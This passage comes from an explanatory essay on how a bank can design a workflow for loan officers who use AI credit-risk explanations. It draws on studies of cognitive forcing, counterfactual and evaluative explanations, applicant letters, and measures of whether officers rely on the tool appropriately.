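| 9. Log complaints and corrections | Taking silence for agreement | Record-keeping | No known trial |

Nobody appears to have tested all nine steps together. The evidence for individual steps comes mostly from online participants who judged meals, house prices or strangers' incomes.

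### Checking the explanation before anyone reads it

The bank can test the tool's reasons by changing the inputs and running the model again. If short job tenure adds 6 points, replacing seven months with a typical three years should lower the estimate from 14% to about 8%. If the estimate stays at 14% and falls only when the postcode changes, the tool's reason is wrong, and the bank should not pass it to the officer.

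Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, doubt that after-the-fact explanations can ever be fully faithful. Many tools explain a complex model by building a simpler one that imitates it. They argue that if the imitation were perfect, people could understand the original model through it, and there would be no black box to explain. They would rather have experts verify an AI's outputs than explain them afterwards.

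Their argument works against approximations such as LIME, but it doesn't rule out a true counterfactual. Running the model once can confirm that "with typical card balances and a £6,000 loan, the estimate would be 9%". Verifying outputs is also difficult in lending, because the bank would have to lend to a random few of the applicants it would normally refuse and see whether they repaid. Even then, a refused applicant would want to know what to change.

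### Recording the officer's view first

The loan officer reads the application before she sees the AI's output. She records that she would lend, and that the applicant's savings reassure her but the credit card balances worry her.

Having to answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, which medicine and aviation used before AI designers did. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives the examples of checklists, diagnostic "time-outs" and having to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

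The best-known test with AI is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds or give their own answer. The table combines these three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly.

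| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI and explanation shown at once | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time without forcing and 48% of the time with forcing. That is an improvement, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions.

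Forcing's 19-point gain on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong should also have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points, but overall accuracy rose by only 1. Participants must therefore have done worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that their accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%, although a difference that small could be due to chance.

If those estimates held elsewhere, forcing would improve accuracy only where the AI was wrong more than about 20% of the time. With an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. A bank might still want to use it if a mistaken refusal did much more harm than a mistaken approval, but it should compare the two harms first.

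Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted and liked these designs less on average, but the differences were not significant. People who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a bank that chose the most popular screen could easily choose one that leads to worse decisions when the system errs.

Forcing also helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers, with the right ingredient and the best substitute, from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups became much better at picking the ingredient, going from 8% to 29% in the high group and from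 9% to 26% in the low group. The difference between the groups is therefore clearer for fully correct answers than for the easier task of picking the ingredient.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a trial with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed most clearly among people low in need for cognition. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* cites several other studies suggesting that people who answer first and then improve may simply be moving closer to the AI, including when it is wrong.

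Unlike a 30-second wait, answering first commits the officer to a belief, which strengthens confirmation bias. An officer who has written "I would lend" may defend that answer. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier studies in which radiologists who judged an image first were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate.

The main reason to prefer it anyway is that it leaves a record, which a wait does not. The bank can later use that record to see whether the officer changed her mind and whether she should have.

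### Showing the explanation

The officer now sees the 14% estimate, the 10% cut-off, the two main reasons and the counterfactual. The loan experiment in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI* gives some support for including the counterfactual. Its 288 participants each judged eight applications. Feature attributions did not make participants more accurate than other forms of AI help. Counterfactuals did improve accuracy, although participants found them harder to understand.

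*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested a version that gives a range of values instead of a single one. In the bank's case, it might state that any card balance below £2,000 would be low enough. Participants could let an AI predict a house price or rely on their own estimate. Feature scores and ordinary counterfactuals barely changed their choices compared with no explanation, but ranges made them far more likely to choose the AI. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house. Choosing the AI more often is an improvement only if people do it when the AI is better than they are, so this result alone doesn't justify using ranges for the officer. An applicant might still find ranges useful because they show how much she needs to change.

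An explanation can also address what the reader is probably thinking. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations built around the difference between the AI's reasoning and a likely human answer. People who saw them became better at the task than people who saw ordinary explanations, with no loss of accuracy. The bank wouldn't need to guess the officer's answer, because she has just recorded it. Its screen could show her that the model doesn't use savings, the fact she most needs to know.

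### Evidence for and against

Before she decides, the officer writes down the card balances as support for the refusal, and the savings and the closure of the town's largest employer as evidence against it.

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposes a larger change called evaluative AI, in which the system need not recommend anything. It helps the person rule out unlikely options, then supplies evidence for and against whichever option she wants to examine.

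Le and colleagues built such a system with a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a fact x, it is:

weight = log( P(x if h is true) / P(x if h is false) )

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 30% of borrowers who default had been in their job for less than a year, compared with 15% of those who repay. Short tenure then doubles the odds of default, so its weight is log 2, or 0.69. With similar invented figures for the other inputs, the refused application has the following weights.

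| Fact | Effect on the odds of default | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months in the job | × 2.0 | +0.69 |
| High card balances | × 1.6 | +0.47 |
| Size of the loan | × 1.2 | +0.18 |
| Income | × 0.8 | −0.22 |
| All four | × 3.07 | +1.12 |

Multiplying the effects assumes the facts are independent once we know whether someone defaults. The average applicant's odds of default are 5 to 95. Multiplying by 3.07 gives 15.4 to 95, or about a 14% chance of default. An officer using evaluative AI would see the rows but not the verdict, with income as visible as job tenure.

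In the experiments by Le and colleagues, participants judged whether house prices were low, medium or high. Those who saw evidence for all three options and no recommendation were more accurate than those who saw a recommendation with its evidence. They also relied less on the AI when it was wrong, though they ignored it slightly more often when it was right. Their written comments show that they focused more on the evidence provided than on their own background knowledge. That could be a disadvantage at the bank, where the officer knows about the closed factory.

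*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such gain. Its 375 participants saw 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median. The scores below are the average squared gap between estimate and truth, so lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

| Help given | Score | Seconds per estimate |
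|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in score could be due to chance, but all three groups with evidence were reliably slower than the other two. In the evaluative group, 63% of participants opened the evidence in every round.

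This result is disappointing for evaluative AI but not decisive. Each person made only four estimates, so the scores are noisy. The AI itself scored only 0.178, so it could do little to improve on the 0.200 that people scored unaided. Le and colleagues also used six facts instead of 20, and displayed the evidence without waiting for a request. A bank that tries evaluative AI should at least display the evidence by default.

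In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026), an AI examined the person's argument instead of presenting its own. Participants predicted house prices in 20 tasks, picked the facts that supported each answer and rated their confidence. The system, which never showed its own prediction, then looked for facts they had missed, facts that did not support their answer and other answers worth considering.

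At the bank, such a system might prompt the officer to say how her confidence would change if she added job tenure to her reasons. After she answered, it would show how the model's confidence in her answer changed, and then how often similar past borrowers had repaid, so that she could check the model against their record.

Compared with ordinary AI recommendations, the method reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance and mental demand. It mainly helped people who were more educated, knew the housing market better or were very familiar with AI. Many loan officers would know their field well, but few would be very familiar with AI.

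Turning an explanation into a question is a lighter way to make people think. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested 204 participants on divisive social topics and found that questions helped them spot logically flawed statements. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports that questions also made people want more information before they made up their minds. But people who became more suspicious of everything would also catch more flawed statements, so the reported gain doesn't rule out that effect. A bank using questions should check that its officers don't start rejecting sound refusals.

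### Colleagues' views, after the officer's own

The officer sees what colleagues did in similar cases only after she has recorded her own view and her evidence. She may then change her mind, and the system keeps both answers.

The delay is based on the cascade model, in which colleagues' views are most informative when each person forms them independently. The officer still gets any local facts in her colleagues' notes, but she can't rely on the notes instead of reading the file. The bank should show her the reasons before the totals, because she can check "the factory closed in March" but not "80% accepted".

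Sometimes the delay will waste her time, because a colleague's note would have answered her question immediately. Urgent warnings, such as a known fault in the model, should appear at the start.

### The reason the applicant hears

Suppose the second reviewer agrees with the model and the refusal stands. The officer has to explain it. In the interviews by Lee and colleagues, the question that loan staff wanted to answer for customers was "Which levers do I need to pull?" A useful letter might read:

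"Our computer model estimated your risk of default at 14%, and we lend only when that risk is 10% or lower. The main reasons were your seven months in your current job and your card balances. With typical card balances and a loan of £6,000, the estimate would have been 9%. If any of our information is wrong, we will correct it and reconsider your application."

The explanation mentions the model, the cut-off and a possible change, without saying that she would struggle to repay. It should also make clear that 9% was the model's estimate on the day, not a promise.

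A language model could draft both this letter and a fuller account for the officer. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) proposes training one model to decide and to write separate explanations for experts and consumers. The bank must also make sure that the two versions agree.

Next, software or someone other than the officer compares the letter with the stored reasons. Every reason in the letter should appear in the record, and the letter should omit a main reason only if there is a note. This would catch a consultant who masks the AI's reason with an invented income threshold, and it would show how often officers leave out card debt because it is awkward to raise. But if officers believe the bank will punish every difference, they may read out the tool's text word for word and stop answering questions.

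The comparison can't cover what the officer says aloud, so she asks the applicant to explain the decision back to her: "Could you tell me in your own words why we turned you down, and what you might do next?" If the applicant answers that the bank only lends to people with steady jobs, the officer can correct the misunderstanding before the applicant passes it on to her husband. The officer should say that she is checking how well she explained the decision, or the applicant will feel she is being tested.

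Good questions also reveal whether the applicant has read too much into the explanation. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants spent two minutes with each explanation of an AI's score for an applicant, then got four questions, including some the explanation could not answer. The officer could likewise ask, "If you pay off your cards and apply for £6,000 in the spring, will we accept you?" The correct answer is that the applicant can't tell from the letter, because the bank may have retrained the model by then.

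When the applicant repeats the explanation back, she mentions that she closed one of the cards two years ago. The officer corrects the file and reruns the model. High card balances now add 1 point instead of 3, so the estimate is 12%. A loan of £6,000 would lower it to 10%, which is within the bank's limit. A week earlier, she would also have had to pay down her cards.

The bank logs the correction along with the source of the bad record. If the same credit agency supplied records of ten other closed cards, the bank should call those applicants too. The log will still miss most mistakes, because many applicants never complain. The bank should also review a random sample of refusals, including ones nobody has questioned.

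### Measuring whether it works

A bank can't tell from refused loans alone whether its officers were right to accept the model's refusals. But it can test them on past applications whose outcomes it knows, mixed with some in which it has planted an error. In a hypothetical test of 100 files, the model gets 80 right and 20 wrong.

| | Before the workflow | With the workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the AI when it is right | 76 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
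| Accepts the AI when it is wrong | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Accepts the AI overall | 92% | 80% |
| Decides correctly overall | 80% | 84% |

A manager who tracked only acceptance would conclude that the workflow had failed. A bonus for acceptance would make this worse by paying officers to ignore what they found.

Two more measures, relay accuracy and error detection, cover the rest of the path. Relay accuracy is the share of explanations in which the applicant hears the recorded main reasons, with nothing false added. The bank can estimate it by ringing a random sample of applicants and asking what they were told. Error detection is the share of planted mistakes that recipients find. Volunteers should do this test with made-up files, as in the FCA experiment, because planting errors in real applicants' letters would be indefensible. The test also needs some correct refusals, so that the bank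 can tell whether an explanation merely makes people dispute every refusal.

Satisfaction is worth recording but can't replace any of these. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), 65% of participants trusted an AI that explained itself with general rules more than one that used examples, and 63% preferred it overall. Those answers don't show which AI led to better decisions. The paper also warns against easy substitute tasks, such as asking people to predict what the AI will say. For the bank, that means testing officers on whole applications under normal time pressure.

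### Three other guides

The most established British guidance is *Explaining decisions made with AI*, by the ICO (the data protection regulator) and The Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI). It sets out good practice and is not a statutory code. The ICO put it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025.

According to Out-Law, a law firm's news service, the guidance's main distinction is between outcome-based explanations, which cover what happened in one decision, and process-based explanations, which cover how the organisation designed and governs the system. The guidance identifies six types of explanation. One gives the reasons for a decision in non-technical language, and another covers whom to contact for a human review. According to LexBlog, the other four cover the data used and the steps taken to make the system fair,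 to make it safe and reliable, and to monitor its effects.

The guidance covers more than the nine steps, which barely address fairness across groups. The letter to an applicant should name someone who can review the decision. But process-based statements, such as a regulator's certificate, don't explain why she was refused, so the letter should give the outcome first.

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had built or used AI and turned the answers into a "playbook" of what people in different roles want explained. They criticise what they call the spoon-feeding model, in which the system explains, the user understands and performance improves. The interviewees wanted to try out inputs, talk to the developers and learn how the system fails. Only about half always wanted explanations or needed better ones. Several needed to explain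 the system to someone else, and one recalled having to tell a commander, "I do not really know how this answer came out".

This suggests adding to the workflow a screen where the officer can change an input and see the new estimate, and a named technician she can call. The Dutch police officers who met their developers twice a year could have benefited from both. Trying out inputs could also lead the officer to overrule the model because she thinks she understands it, as the allocators at Tapestry did with a simple model. The interviewees were senior or mid-career specialists with postgraduate degrees, who may enjoy exploring a model more than a busy loan officer would.

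In *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) treats understanding an AI as a job for the whole organisation. The chapter draws on case studies of predictive maintenance, in which AI forecasts when machines will need repair. Specialists interpret the output together, adapt their work and refine the system's rules. Herrmann adds that management's rules take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice.

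Lack of time is probably the biggest threat to a nine-step workflow. If it adds six minutes to each refusal, an officer with 40 refusals a day needs four extra hours. Without them, she will type "none" in the box for contrary evidence and copy the tool's reasons into the letter, and the bank's records will show checks that never took place. The bank would do better to use the full workflow for cases where the estimate is near the cut-off or the reasons are odd, and for a random sample of the rest. Every refusal could still get the automated check and a proper letter.

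### Allowing for a bias or exploiting it

Someone who knows that officers copy their colleagues can wait to show them their colleagues' views until they have formed their own. The same person could instead exploit this tendency by putting "94% of your colleagues accept this tool's refusals" at the top of the screen, and that statement might be true.

A true message is informative only if it would have been less likely to be true had the tool been unsound. Suppose an officer thinks the tool is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and consider two messages.

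| Message | Chance of its being true if the tool is sound | Chance if the tool is unsound | Officer should now be this sure the tool is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Colleagues tested it on past loans and recommend it" | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| "Most colleagues accept its refusals" | 95% | 90% | 51% |

If officers accept refusals by default, most will accept an unsound tool's refusals too, so the second message should persuade hardly anyone. If it raises acceptance as much as the first does, it works through social proof rather than information. The same applies to endorsements by a director or regulator.

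The bank can test this by comparing tools, or versions of a tool, whose quality it knows. An informative message should raise acceptance of the good tools more than of the bad ones. Comparing right and wrong outputs of a single tool wouldn't test the message fairly, because even an honest endorsement doesn't tell the officer which refusals are mistaken.

A message that persuades officers to follow the tool regardless of its quality will still persuade them after the bank retrains the model and makes it worse. A manager might reply that the tool is better than the officers, so anything that makes them follow it improves decisions. This is a serious argument, since the participants who judged used cars would have done better by always agreeing with the AI. But a manager who believes it can publish the accuracy figures, which would give officers a good reason to follow the tool. If those figures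 show that officers add nothing, the bank could automate the decision openly and stop presenting officers as a safeguard.

Another useful test is whether a technique would still work if the bank described it honestly to its officers. The bank can tell them, "We ask for your view first because people tend to follow the screen", and the step still works. It could hardly tell them, "We give you ten minutes to read the explanation because deadlines make people value it more." Delaying colleagues' views passes, even though it temporarily withholds true information. The delay also improves that information, because the figure the officer eventually sees counts separate judgements.

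An officer's acceptance can improve a decision, but an applicant's acceptance only ends the discussion, so accuracy is not a reason to encourage it. "Nine in ten applicants accept our decision without an appeal" may be true, but it will discourage people with an error in their file as much as people without one. The bank could instead say, "Of the applicants who asked us to check their file last year, one in eight found a mistake." This also describes what other people did, but it gives an applicant some idea of whether checking is worth the time. The bank should add that those who asked may have had more reason than most to suspect a mistake.
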